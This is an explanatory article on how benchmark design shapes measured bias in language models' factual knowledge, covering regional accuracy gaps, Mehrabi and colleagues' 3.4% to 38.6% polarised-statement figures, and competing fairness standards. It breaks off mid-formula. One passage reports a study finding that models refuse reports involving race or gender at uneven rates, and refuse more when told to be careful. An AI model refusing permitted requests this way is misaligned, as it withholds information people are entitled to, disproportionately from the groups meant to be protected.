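# Measuring bias in the factual knowledge of language models: how benchmark design changes the share of facts found to be skewed

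## What it means to test a model's factual knowledge for bias

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its training text includes encyclopaedias, news and much of the public web, so it can answer factual questions, such as where Dante was born or how many people live in Chad. To test this knowledge for bias, researchers ask a model many such questions, group them by the region, gender, race or other category to which the fact or its subject belongs, and look for systematic differences in the answers between groups.

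People usually report a study of bias by a single figure, but these figures can measure different things. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) classed 38.6% of the statements about social groups in one large collection as favourable or unfavourable to the group. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) found that the errors of twenty language models were about one and a half times as large for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. Both results are called bias, but the first describes the collection and was produced without asking a language model any questions. The second is a difference in accuracy, which would exist even if no model wrote anything unkind about Africa.

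### How facts get into a model, and how they come out

During training, a language model predicts the next word of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model) to make that word slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The model picks up facts only through this process, as tendencies to predict certain words. For example, after the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris".

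Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this process under controlled conditions. They trained a small model of 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. To distinguish knowledge from memory of particular sentences, they tested the model on wordings it had not seen in training for that person. The model first learned which birthplaces, employers and other attributes were common overall. Progress then stalled, and the stall lasted longer when the population was larger. The model began to link individuals to the right attributes only after this stall, and it was slowest with those who appeared least often.

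As soon as the model could recall individuals, it also made confident but wrong predictions about people it had never encountered. A language model that doesn't know a fact can therefore still give what looks like a real answer, quite possibly the common one for that kind of question.

This was a toy setting, but work on real training runs points the same way. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the training text. Each encounter strengthened a fact a little, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. A model therefore probably recalls best what people have written about most. The usual proxies for how much has been written about a person, place or event (its prominence) are page views and search results. A gap between two groups may reflect only a difference in prominence, but that does not make it harmless.

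Factual recall means answering from what training has left in the parameters, without looking anything up. Many current products do look things up, and models can score very differently on the two abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of the recall questions and 73.2% of the search questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% and 83.8%. The two sets contain different questions, so these differences are not simply the effect of the search tool. Moayeri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by putting the same questions to a model from the company Cohere with and without web retrieval. Retrieval cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shrank the gap between rich and poor countries from 0.15 to 0.02. This result comes from one 2023 model, but it is reason enough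 to check whether the model could search when interpreting any published figure.

### From filling in blanks to graded answers

The method grew out of the knowledge base, an older way of storing facts as a collection of statements, often in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Wikidata, the volunteer-edited companion to Wikipedia, is one example. To find Dante's birthplace, a user supplies the subject and the relation and gets back the object. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could do the same job. Their test, the LAMA probe (for "LAnguage Model Analysis"), turned each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model scored a point if it ranked the right word above every other word in a list of about 21,000.

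The strongest model tested, Google's BERT-large, scored 32.3% on some 34,000 facts from Wikidata. That was impressive in 2019, though always giving the most frequent answer for each relation, such as the same country every time, would have scored 22%. BERT-large also did better on answers that its training text mentioned often. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome slightly above the correct answer, Florence.

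Some of the probe's limits came from its design. Answers had to be a single word, which ruled out New York and many other places and people. Each relation had one hand-written template, and other templates gave better or worse results, so Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. Later research supports their caution. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites findings that models answer paraphrases of the same question inconsistently, and that models trained on "A is B" fail to infer the reverse.

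LAMA is now outdated. Today's models write whole sentences, and current benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers) consist of ordinary questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions for models without access to search. One asks for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and any answer between 33.7586 and 33.8022 counts as correct. Haas, Yona and colleagues made the set by cleaning an earlier one from OpenAI, in which 119 of 4,326 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Such a concentration has little effect on an overall score, but it could badly distort a comparison between Latin America and other regions.

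A correct free-form answer can be worded in many ways, so a second language model, the model judge, compares it with the reference answer. *Cortex* (2026) gives a typical instruction, telling the judge to return one letter if the answer is correct, another if it is incorrect and a third if the model declined to answer. Declining includes saying "I don't know", refusing outright and answering too vaguely to make a claim. Scores have risen a long way since BERT. In early December 2026, the leading model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of questions correctly, even though the firm had already removed questions that had become too easy.

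A score of this kind doesn't measure bias, and it can hide it. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists, models consistently did worst on content about Africa and Asia, but North American content made up 78% of the questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of the North American questions right and 50% of the others. Its overall score of 73.4% looks respectable, but its accuracy gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares answered correctly for the two groups, is 30 points.

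### One question from start to finish

Moayeri and colleagues drew eleven national statistics, including the unemployment rate, from the World Bank, which publishes them for about 200 countries. Their fact set, the collection of facts from which a benchmark's questions come, therefore covers Malawi and Germany equally, with one question per statistic for each country and 2,225 questions in all. Because unemployment changes from year to year, they used the average of the last three years of data as the correct answer. The rate for any single year differs from that average by about 9%, so a model that gives an accurate figure for a single year still loses marks.

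The researchers then grouped countries using the World Bank's seven regions and four income groups, so they did not define the groups themselves.

Every prompt contained an instruction to provide only the number, a worked example for Switzerland, and the question. When the researchers replaced Switzerland with Mali and reran the test on the openly available models, the gap in average error between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa fell from 0.169 to 0.087.

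To score an answer, a program extracts the number *a* from the model's reply and compares it with the true value *b*:

error = |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

An exact answer scores 0 and a very wrong one scores close to 1. In about 11% of cases, the program found no usable number, mostly because the model had not given one, and the researchers left those cases out. The denominator for averages and percentages is therefore the number of questions with a usable answer, which is smaller than the number asked.

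The last step is to average the errors within each group. With invented figures for four countries it looks like this:

| Country | Region | True rate (%) | Model's answer (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 5 | 4 | 0.20 |
| B | X | 8 | 10 | 0.20 |
| C | Y | 6 | 6 | 0.00 |
| D | Y | 3 | 12 | 0.75 |

Region X has an average error of 0.20, and region Y has one of 0.375. In the actual study, the average error across all eleven statistics and twenty models was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. Calling that difference a bias assumes a standard for what counts as unbiased. Here the standard is equal error for every region, but other studies use different ones.

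Region Y contains both the only exact answer in the table and the worst one. The figure for country D is badly wrong, but on its own it is only a mistake, as Rome for Florence was, since any error a model makes about people will affect some group. Bias is a pattern across many answers in which the errors fall more heavily on one group than on another, or lean in one direction.

Four countries are too few to show such a pattern, since some region always comes last. To find out how large a gap chance would produce, Moayeri and colleagues randomly sorted the countries into seven groups ten times and measured the gap between the best and worst groups each time. For nearly all the models, the gap between the real regions was much larger. The ranking was also fairly consistent across models, with Sub-Saharan Africa last for 75% of them.

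### Five findings that go by the name of bias

Lower accuracy about a group is only one of the things that studies report under this heading. There are at least five, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Polarised statements, which express a positive or negative view of a group: a knowledge base contains "lawyers are dishonest", or, on the flattering side, "British people are brilliant".
- Lower accuracy about a group: a model's figures for European countries are mostly close and its figures for African countries mostly are not.
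- Answers pulled towards the place where the question's language is spoken: a model that receives a question in Italian about the official languages of Canada gives too much weight to Italian, an example from Munis, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025), in *FIBER*.
- Answers that depart from real statistics: a model describes a hundred physicists and makes five of them women, in a country where (say) the official figure is twenty.
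- Too few facts about a group: women make up 28.71% of the people with a stated gender in Wikidata, according to Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Munis and colleagues tested four small models, and the one whose answers leaned least towards Italy or Turkey, Gemma-3-4B, was also the least accurate, so it would be odd to call it the fairest. They say its behaviour needs further investigation.

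A model can also cover every group equally and still make polarised statements about some of them. Mehrabi and colleagues examined COMeT, a model trained on a knowledge base called ConceptNet to generate new "common sense" statements. They had it produce the same number of statements for every group. The output still included "mexican" as a cause of poverty and "muslim" as a cause of terrorism.

A shortage exists only relative to some standard. Kronk reports that countries in Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of the citizenship statements in Wikidata and 14% of the world's population. That is a large excess relative to population, but population may not be the right standard for a collection that consists largely of notable people. The size of the reported bias depends on which standard is used.

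Polarised statements are the only ones that nobody checks against a fact. Mehrabi and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label each sentence positive, negative or neutral, with the name of the group masked. A sentence can therefore be classed as polarised or neutral whether or not it is true.

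## How one study found both 3.4% and 38.6% of "facts" to be biased

*‘That’s Just Common Sense’* (Gruet, 2022), a press release from the University of Southern California, announced that researchers there had found bias in up to 38.6% of the "facts" used by AI. That figure is the highest of four percentages in Mehrabi and colleagues' November 2021 study of polarised statements, and the lowest is 3.4%. All four use the same list of groups and the same definition of a polarised statement, so the study shows how much the choice of facts alone can change the percentage.

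### From a list of words to a percentage

Mehrabi and colleagues examined two collections of "common sense", or general knowledge that people rarely need to look up. ConceptNet stores statements as triples, such as (dog, HasA, tail). GenericsKB stores whole sentences, such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere".

The researchers began with 329 target words in four categories: origin, religion, gender and profession. Most came from an earlier test of stereotypes. The list includes "Mexican", "Muslim", "grandmother" and about 120 occupations. It also includes country names and words like "Bible", "Jihad" and "army", which do not name groups of people in the ordinary sense. The researchers searched for these words and found over 100,000 ConceptNet triples and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences.

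They then turned each triple into a short sentence and replaced the target word with a placeholder such as "XYZ", because a classifier's associations with a word like "lawyers" could otherwise affect the label.

The study used two classifiers. The first, a rule-based program called VADER, measures sentiment, the emotional tone of the words. VADER was built for social media posts and gives each sentence a score between −1 and 1. Scores of 0.05 or more count as positive and scores of −0.05 or less as negative, so the neutral band is narrow.

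The second measures regard, a narrower idea from *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019). Regard is about whether a sentence would change what most people think of the person or group in it. Under that study's annotation guidelines, "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor" has no effect on regard because the murder reveals nothing about XYZ's characteristics, though a sentiment classifier would probably label it negative.

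The last step is a simple percentage:

polarised share = 100 × (positive statements + negative statements) / all statements containing a target word

If 1,000 triples contain a target word, and the classifier labels 20 of them positive and 14 negative, the polarised share is 3.4%. The actual results were as follows:

| Knowledge base | Statements containing a target word | Polarised, by sentiment | Polarised, by regard |
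|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | over 100,000 | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| GenericsKB | about 30,000 | 36.5% | 38.6% |

Switching collections multiplies the result by eight or eleven, depending on the classifier, whereas the choice of classifier changes it by only about one or two percentage points. If the researchers had pooled the two collections, they would have reported roughly 12% using the regard classifier, which would have been equally correct.

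The denominator is the number of statements that contain a target word. Gruet introduces the subject with "Water is wet" and "Dogs bark", and a later heading says that more than a third of "those 'facts'" are biased, but the study didn't count statements of that kind. The regard classifier labelled about 11,600 of the roughly 3.4 million sentences in GenericsKB as polarised, so the study showed 0.3% of all the "facts" in the collection to be polarised. That figure wouldn't make a better headline, because it includes sentences that could not insult anyone, such as those about water.

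The share found to be biased also depends on the mix of target words. Measured by regard, the polarised share of ConceptNet averaged 2.2% across the words for origin, 5.9% for gender, 10.0% for religion and 13.0% for profession. A study that applied the same method to ConceptNet but covered only occupations could have reported a figure several times higher than 3.4%.

### Why the two collections differ

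ConceptNet began as a project in which volunteers wrote down everyday knowledge, but most of its contents now come from Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers write online. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) reported that Wiktionary supplied 18.1 million of ConceptNet's 21 million links, across many languages. Many of these links describe words rather than the world. For instance, one relation marks synonyms, and another connects "driving" to "drive". A third, HasContext, connects a word to its topic or regional dialect. ConceptNet's documentation gives the example of "arvo", Australian slang for afternoon, which is linked to Australia.

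ConceptNet's entry for "british" (*en british*) therefore links to "high street", "sellotape", "flick knife" and "sickle cell anaemia", the last presumably because of its British spelling. Most links like these are neutral, and there are so many of them that the polarised share stays low.

The triples that aren't neutral can mislead. Mehrabi and colleagues found phrases such as "actual bodily harm", "antisocial behaviour order" and "bedevilled" in negatively labelled triples for "british". The first two are terms from British law, and the third is the British spelling of "bedeviled". Gruet includes British people among the groups that the data discriminates against, but at least some of the evidence seems to be dictionary labels. The phrases for "female" are more mixed. "Weaker sex" expresses a prejudice, "cervical cancer" is a disease, and "arbitrageuse" is just the feminine form of "arbitrageur",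 a kind of trader.

Another complication is that ConceptNet, as Speer and colleagues explain, stores words in lower case and mostly doesn't separate their meanings. "Turkey", "China" and "Polish" are all on the target list, and they share entries with the bird, crockery and shoe polish. A search by word alone would collect statements about these too.

Some of the prejudice is real, though, and some of it was apparently meant as a joke. ConceptNet contains the triples (politician, CapableOf, tell lies), (church, AtLocation, child molesters) and (grandmother, CapableOf, forward numerous annoying prayer emails).

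Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) built *GenericsKB* quite differently, starting with 1.7 billion sentences, nearly all from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites, which belong mainly to American universities. They wrote 27 filtering rules to find generics, which are sentences that make a blanket statement about a category, such as "Tigers are striped". The rules favour sentences that open with a plain plural noun and exclude any that contain a negation, a digit or a word like "could" or "would".

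The rules work well for tigers and trees, but when the subject is people, they select sentences with the grammatical form of a stereotype. "Lawyers are dishonest" has the right form to pass. The rules reject "Lawyers are not dishonest" because it contains a negation, "Lawyers could be dishonest" because it contains a hedge, and any sentence giving the percentage of lawyers who have been caught lying because it contains digits.

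Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues tried to filter out opinions. They asked crowdworkers to judge 10,000 sentences and reject subjective ones, then trained a model on those judgements to score the rest. In a check of 100 sentences from the higher-quality edition, two annotators accepted an average of 85% as useful general truths. The filtering still let through some opinion, such as a sentence that describes democracy as wolves and a lamb voting on lunch.

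Sentence length probably contributes as well. A ConceptNet triple typically makes a three-word sentence, whereas a sentence from a web page has more room for a word that a classifier treats as positive or negative. *MGen* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2025) contains over three million generics from web pages and academic papers, with an average length of 16.65 words. Apart from words like "the", the most common word in them was "people", which was not in the top 50 for the source documents. "People" ranked fourth in the higher-quality edition of GenericsKB. Writers evidently use generics to generalise about other people. University websites of 2001 presumably had plenty of history, medicine and social science, which often mention groups because something has gone wrong.

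Nobody seems to have measured separately how much each of these differences contributes. One could begin by comparing only the ConceptNet relations that describe what a group is like or does, such as HasProperty and CapableOf, with GenericsKB sentences of similar length.

A few words may also dominate the GenericsKB figure. Mehrabi and colleagues found that some target words had up to about 6,000 sentences each. One such word would supply about a fifth of the 30,000 sentences. "He" and "she" are also targets, but they should hardly appear because the filtering rules exclude personal pronouns.

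### How often people agreed with the classifiers

All four percentages depend on labels assigned by software. To check those labels, Mehrabi and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB as showing favouritism, prejudice or neither. Three workers rated each statement.

The classifiers matched the human labels in 60.9% to 83.1% of cases, depending on the collection and the classifier. The human labels are themselves an uncertain standard, because the workers' agreement with each other was moderate at best. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.50 and 0.38 for the two collections.

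Overall agreement also doesn't show which way the errors go. When labelling prejudice in GenericsKB, the regard classifier made many more false alarms than misses. Its "prejudice" label had a precision of 0.333, meaning that human raters agreed with one in three of the sentences it flagged, and a recall of 0.809, meaning that it caught about four in five of the sentences the raters called prejudiced.

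With these two numbers, one can estimate what share the human raters would have found. Suppose the classifier flags 10 sentences in every 100 as prejudiced:

- Sentences that are flagged and also prejudiced by human labels: 10 × 0.333 = 3.33
- All sentences that are prejudiced by human labels: 3.33 / 0.809 = 4.1

So 10 percentage points of flagged prejudice correspond to about 4 by human judgement. This correction applies only to the negative part of the 38.6%, because the positive part would need its own precision and recall.

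It also assumes that the labelled sentences are a fair sample of the collection, which they probably are not. Mehrabi and colleagues made sure that favouritism, prejudice and neutral statements were all well represented, presumably based on the classifiers' labels, since no others existed yet. This has little effect on precision, which concerns only flagged sentences. But if the sample has too few unflagged sentences, it also has too few of the biased sentences that the classifier missed, so the measured recall is too high.

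An invented example shows how much the sampling could matter. Suppose the classifier flagged 170 of 510 sampled sentences. At a precision of 0.333, human labelers would have judged about 57 of those prejudiced. A recall of 0.809 then implies 70 prejudiced sentences in total, so the classifier missed 13 of them among the 340 it didn't flag, or 3.9%. In the full collection, 90 of every 100 sentences are unflagged, so that rate adds 3.5 missed cases per 100 sentences to the 3.3 caught. The corrected share is then nearly 7%, not 4%. Either way it is below 10%, but anyone designing such a test should label a random sample, or record how the sample was drawn and weight the results accordingly.

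### The model trained on ConceptNet

Gruet also reports that the algorithms produced information "even more biased than the data they were given", and quotes Pei Zhou, one of the researchers, as saying that biased data "tends to be amplified". The main evidence concerns COMeT, which *COMET* (2019) introduced to extend knowledge bases automatically. Given a subject and a relation, COMeT generates the missing object. It learned from ordinary text before it was trained on ConceptNet.

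Mehrabi and colleagues gave COMeT each of the 329 target words with each of its 34 relations and kept the ten most probable completions. That makes about 112,000 triples. They also trained a second version of COMeT, from whose training data they had removed every triple that the classifiers labelled positive or negative. The polarised shares were as follows:

| Who or what labelled the output | COMeT | COMeT trained on filtered data |
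|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | 37.4% | 36.8% |
| Regard classifier | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| Human raters (sample only) | 44.2% | 39.5% |

The sixfold gap between ConceptNet's 3.4% and COMeT's 21.8%, both measured by regard, can't be read simply as amplification, because the two figures cover different mixtures of statements. ConceptNet contains a triple only if a person or a dictionary supplied it. COMeT had to generate ten answers for every combination, including what "mexican" causes and what "grandmother" desires.

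An example with invented figures shows how that could raise the share without the model amplifying any bias. Suppose a target word has 100 triples in ConceptNet. Ninety-five are dictionary links, all neutral, and five describe what the group is like or does. Three of those five are polarised, so the polarised share is 3%. Now suppose a model reproduces this pattern exactly, so that 60% of its descriptions are polarised and none of its other statements are. If 12 of the 34 relations call for descriptions, the polarised share of its output is 12/34 × 60%, or 21%. The share is higher only because the model had to produce far more descriptions. A fair comparison would use the same target words and relations for ConceptNet and the model, and give each relation the same weight.

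The human figure of 44.2% has a similar problem. The raters saw only the top three completions for three relations (CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty), which are among the most likely to produce a judgement about a group. We therefore can't conclude from their ratings that the classifiers missed half of the polarised statements in the whole output.

The filtered version gives another reason to doubt that COMeT amplified the bias in ConceptNet. If ConceptNet's polarised triples were the main source of COMeT's polarised output, removing them should have lowered the polarised share a great deal, but the two classifiers found that it fell by only about half a point. The human raters saw a larger improvement, of 4.7 points, but the share of triples they accepted as valid common sense also fell, from 55.8% to 49.9%. The filter inevitably missed some prejudice, but much of the polarised output probably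 came from somewhere else, perhaps from the ordinary text the model first learned from, or from having to give an answer for every combination. Amplification is still possible, but the study doesn't establish it.

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested a short-story generator trained on ConceptNet and a second knowledge base. For some words in the religion category, up to 60% of its sentences were negative. But the prompts invited opinions, with openings such as "People are talking about what they think of XYZ".

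### Whether a polarised statement is a biased one

Mehrabi and colleagues have a reasonable case for using sentiment and regard as proxies for bias, which is harder to measure directly. They worry that systems may mistake prejudice for common sense. A knowledge base presents "lawyers are dishonest" as generally true of lawyers, so any such loaded statement overgeneralises to people it doesn't fit. Praise also counts because it overgeneralises too, and it favours some groups over others. The 130,000 statements were too many to read by hand, and the comparison with human raters was meant to show that the classifiers were close enough to human judgement.

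However, many true and harmless statements are polarised. "Prisoner" is one of the target words, and few informative statements about prisoners sound positive. "Firefighters rescue people from burning buildings" is a compliment, but few people would want it removed from a collection of common sense. A statement about war in Syria or Yemen, which are also targets, may be both negative and correct.

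*The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of bias in knowledge bases, offers a partial reply. A collection in which every US president is a man is accurate, but a system that draws conclusions from it may treat women as unable to hold the office. True statements can therefore do harm, which is a good reason to look beyond accuracy. The example does little to support using the classifiers, though, because "the president is a man" is neutral in both sentiment and regard.

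Neutral statements can be as stereotyped as any others. Under the annotation guidelines for *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, a sentence saying that XYZ worked as a waitress counts as having no clear effect on regard, so a collection that described every woman as a waitress could have a polarised share of zero.

A polarised share also doesn't measure differences between groups. If 20% of the statements about every group were negative, the collection would be unpleasant, but equally so to every group. Mehrabi and colleagues measured these differences separately, by the variance of the shares across target words. For negative regard it was 8.74 in ConceptNet and 238 in GenericsKB, which means that the share for a typical target word was about 3 percentage points from the average in ConceptNet and 15 in GenericsKB (the standard deviations). This spread is closer to the usual meaning of bias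 than the polarised share is, but some of it must be due to chance. GenericsKB has an average of about 90 sentences per target word and far fewer for many of them, and a word with only four sentences goes from 0% to 25% when a classifier labels one of them negative.

### The study and its press release

Gruet gives the full range, from 3.4% to 38.6%, and names the collection behind each figure, but the headline and the heading "More than a third of those 'facts' are biased" use only the higher figure. The 38.6% is for GenericsKB, which Gruet calls "a smaller player in the AI game", and the 3.4% is for ConceptNet, which Gruet describes as the most widely used collection of its kind. Both models the researchers tested had learned from ConceptNet.

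Elsewhere, the press release does not distinguish the collections from the models. Several of the associations it lists, such as policemen with death, match triples that the COMeT model generated. It also reports that the data shows women more negatively than men, but Kraft and Usbeck write that the same study found no significant difference by gender.

Mehrabi and colleagues were more restrained in the abstract of their published paper, which gives no percentages. In an earlier version they referred to "severe biases and disparities" in ConceptNet, but in the final one they wrote only that they "establish the presence of bias" in both collections.

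No one appears to have independently re-measured either figure. Kraft and Usbeck describe the study without repeating it. They complain that researchers in this field seldom check whether their measures capture what people mean by bias, and that the line between weak bias and random variation is mostly vague. But they are mainly criticizing a different family of measures, which work on numerical representations of knowledge bases, and they credit Mehrabi and colleagues with being unusually clear about the harms they had in mind. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues studied the language of GenericsKB in 2025, but not its treatment of groups.

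## Deciding what an unbiased answer would be

A bias score measures how far a model's answers depart from those researchers would accept as unbiased. Mehrabi and colleagues counted any neutral statement as unbiased, while Moayeri and colleagues counted answers as unbiased if the errors were the same size for every region. Studies of gender and race often use other standards, and the same answers can look heavily biased or nearly perfect depending on the standard.

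WinoBias, a 2018 test of gender bias, contains a sentence about a secretary who went to a meeting with a construction worker "because he was asked to". Grammar doesn't settle which of them "he" is. In the United States, about 92% of secretaries and 4% of construction workers are women. Three common standards give different accounts of what an unbiased model would do here:

- Balance: it links each occupation to men and to women equally often.
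- Refusal: it replies that it cannot tell.
- Statistical alignment: it links an occupation to men to the extent that men actually do that job.

Equal accuracy, the standard used in most comparisons between countries, doesn't apply to this sentence because the sentence has no correct answer. It would apply to sentences whose wording determines the pronoun, and a model would meet it by choosing the right pronoun as often for female construction workers as for male ones.

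### The case for each standard

Equal accuracy is probably the easiest standard to defend. If people in Malawi and Germany each ask a model about their own country, it is hard to see why one of them should get worse answers. But a model can meet this standard by being equally bad for everyone. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly for each of two groups has no accuracy gap, while one that scores 95% for one group and 85% for the other has a 10-point gap but serves both far better.

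The argument for balance is that users ask models about individuals. A particular secretary may be a man even if most secretaries are women, and a model that always assumes otherwise will repeat that assumption to millions of people. Lan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *F2Bench*, object that this ignores real differences. Women outnumber men in nursing, for example, and Muslims are more likely than Christians to attend mosques. Identical treatment is sometimes a mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the military draft in the United States, which applies only to men.

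Refusing to answer avoids singling anyone out, and "I can't tell" is the right answer for the sentence about the secretary, but refusal is less attractive when the model has useful information to give. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found that models often refuse reports from people whose description includes a trait such as race or gender, at rates that differ by trait. The lost information disproportionately concerns the groups that developers meant to protect. Telling the model to be careful made it refuse more often and worsened its results. Refusals can therefore be biased, and a study that counts every refusal as unbiased will miss this.

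Someone has to choose a statistic and read it correctly before it can serve as the standard for an unbiased answer, even if, as supporters of statistical alignment point out, anyone can look up a statistic while people disagree about what equal treatment requires. One of the "given facts" in F2Bench, which Lan and colleagues use to judge whether models respect the evidence, is that the prevalence of depression is 68.81% among women and 31.19% among men. These numbers add up to 100, so they almost certainly mean that 68.81% of people with depression are women and 31.19% are men. A model that rejected the claim that 69% of women are depressed would be right, but it would contradict the benchmark.

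A statistic can also be accurate and still reflect discrimination. If employers have kept women out of a trade, a model that reproduces the trade's gender ratio is accurate, but people who want the ratio to change may reasonably not want software to repeat it.

### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, scored each of seventeen models by balance, refusal and alignment. They used the ambiguous sentences from WinoBias, each of which contains a pronoun and two occupations, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. The models had to say whom the pronoun referred to, and "unknown" was always one of the three options.

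For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was female:

Score(x) = P(x | female) − P(x | male)

Here P(x | female) is the share of sentences with a female pronoun in which the model chose occupation x. A score of 1 means that it always chose x for "she" and never for "he". A score of −1 means the reverse, and 0 means that the pronoun made no difference. The three measures are:

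- Balance = the average of |Score(x)| over all occupations. The ideal is 0.
- Refusal = the share of answers that were "unknown". The ideal is 1.
- Alignment = the slope β of the line Score(x) = β × (share of women in x) + β₀ that best fits the occupations. The ideal is 2.

The ideal slope is 2 because an occupation with no women should score −1 and one with only women should score 1, so the score rises by 2 as the share of women goes from 0 to 1. The figures for the share of women come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For three of the occupations, the scores would be:

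| Occupation | Share of women | Perfectly balanced model | Perfectly aligned model | Model that always follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 88% | 0 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Designer | 55% | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Carpenter | 3% | 0 | −0.94 | −1 |

The last column is included because "agreeing with the statistics" could mean either always picking the likelier occupation or picking occupations in proportion to the statistics. Always picking the likelier one, even when the odds are only 55 to 45, gives the most correct guesses, but Ko and colleagues ask for proportional answers. Across their 40 occupations, a model that always followed the majority would have a slope of about 3.2, well above the ideal.

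These are some of the results for the WinoBias sentences:

| Model | Balance (ideal 0) | Refusal (ideal 1) | Alignment (ideal 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.574 | 0.001 | 2.098 |
| GPT-4 | 0.422 | 0.001 | 1.537 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.070 | 0.489 | 0.091 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.080 | 0.338 | 0.027 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.242 | 0.170 | −0.859 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was the most biased of the seventeen models by balance and the least biased by alignment. All seventeen date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence about current products, but the two measures conflict whatever the model. The American workforce is so uneven across these occupations that a perfectly aligned model would score about 0.46 on balance, so no model can be ideal by both measures unless the workforce changes.

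GPT-4o mini matches the statistics a little less closely than its slope suggests, though. Its balance score of 0.574 is a quarter higher than 0.46, so on average it linked occupations to one gender more strongly than the workforce does. The slope doesn't show this because it measures only how steeply the scores rise with the share of women, and errors above and below the line can cancel out. A study that uses this standard should also report the average distance between each occupation's score and its ideal score.

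The low balance scores are hard to interpret for a different reason: random guessing would also produce them. A model that chose among the three options at random would be almost perfectly balanced, since it would ignore the pronoun, and it would answer "unknown" 33.3% of the time. Mistral 7B answered "unknown" 33.8% of the time. Ko and colleagues describe the Mistral models as consistently close to an unbiased state, but these results look very much like guessing.

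The balance score also doesn't show the direction of a bias, because it uses absolute values. Qwen2 7B Instruct has a moderate balance score, and only its negative slope shows that it tended to link occupations to the gender less common in them. Ko and colleagues suspect that its developers overcorrected.

The real-world statistics also required some judgement. The researchers had to match everyday job names to official categories, and their "mechanic" combines car mechanics with mechanical engineers. "Accountant" and "auditor" share one official category, so its ratio counts twice, as does the ratio for "chief" and "CEO". The data covers only two genders and the United States, so a model that matches it perfectly might still be quite wrong about people in another country.

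### What 58 people preferred

To find out which standard is closest to what people want, Ko and colleagues surveyed 58 people, 25 of whom had a background in AI ethics or a related field. Half of them saw questions such as "What is a more suitable job for a male living in the United States?", and the other half saw the same questions about a female. The options were a mostly male occupation, a mostly female one, and "Not Sure". The instructions told participants to quickly choose the answer they would find least objectionable from a chatbot.

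The researchers scored the choices just as they had scored the models. The whole group scored 0.479 for balance, 0.255 for refusal and 1.414 for alignment. The experts chose "Not Sure" more often than the others (32.0% against 20.6%), but their alignment was only slightly lower. Ko and colleagues conclude that people tend to prefer answers that match the statistics over balanced or evasive ones.

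The survey is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Each participant saw questions about only one gender, so nobody could compare a balanced set of answers with an unbalanced one. The answers could be balanced only if two separate groups of 29 people happened to choose alike. The word "suitable" is also ambiguous. Someone who picks "carpenter" for a man may be predicting what job he has, or may think that men make better carpenters, and quick answers probably bring out familiar associations in either case. The groups were also so small that one person's answer changes an occupation's share by more than three percentage points. At most, the survey suggests that people object less to a stereotyped answer than the designers of safety training might expect, but it can't show which standard is fair.

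### Questions with a correct answer and questions without one

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, argue that different kinds of questions need different standards. Their benchmark, Fact-or-Fair, starts from 19 US statistics, including unemployment, life expectancy and voter turnout. Its objective questions ask which gender or race has the highest or lowest figure. Its subjective questions describe an everyday scenario with randomly generated profiles and require the model to pick someone, although nothing in the scenario makes one group the right choice.

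They score both kinds of question in two ways. The factuality score is the share of answers that name the group with the highest or lowest rate in the official statistics. The entropy score measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ logₖ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that name group i, and k is the number of groups. The score is 0 if the model always names the same group and 1 if it names all of them equally often.

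Huang and colleagues proved that a high score on one measure limits the other. Suppose a share *a* of the answers is correct. The remaining answers, 1 − *a*, contribute the most entropy when they are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, so the highest possible entropy score is:

maximum = −*a* logₖ *a* − (1 − *a*) logₖ((1 − *a*) / (k − 1))

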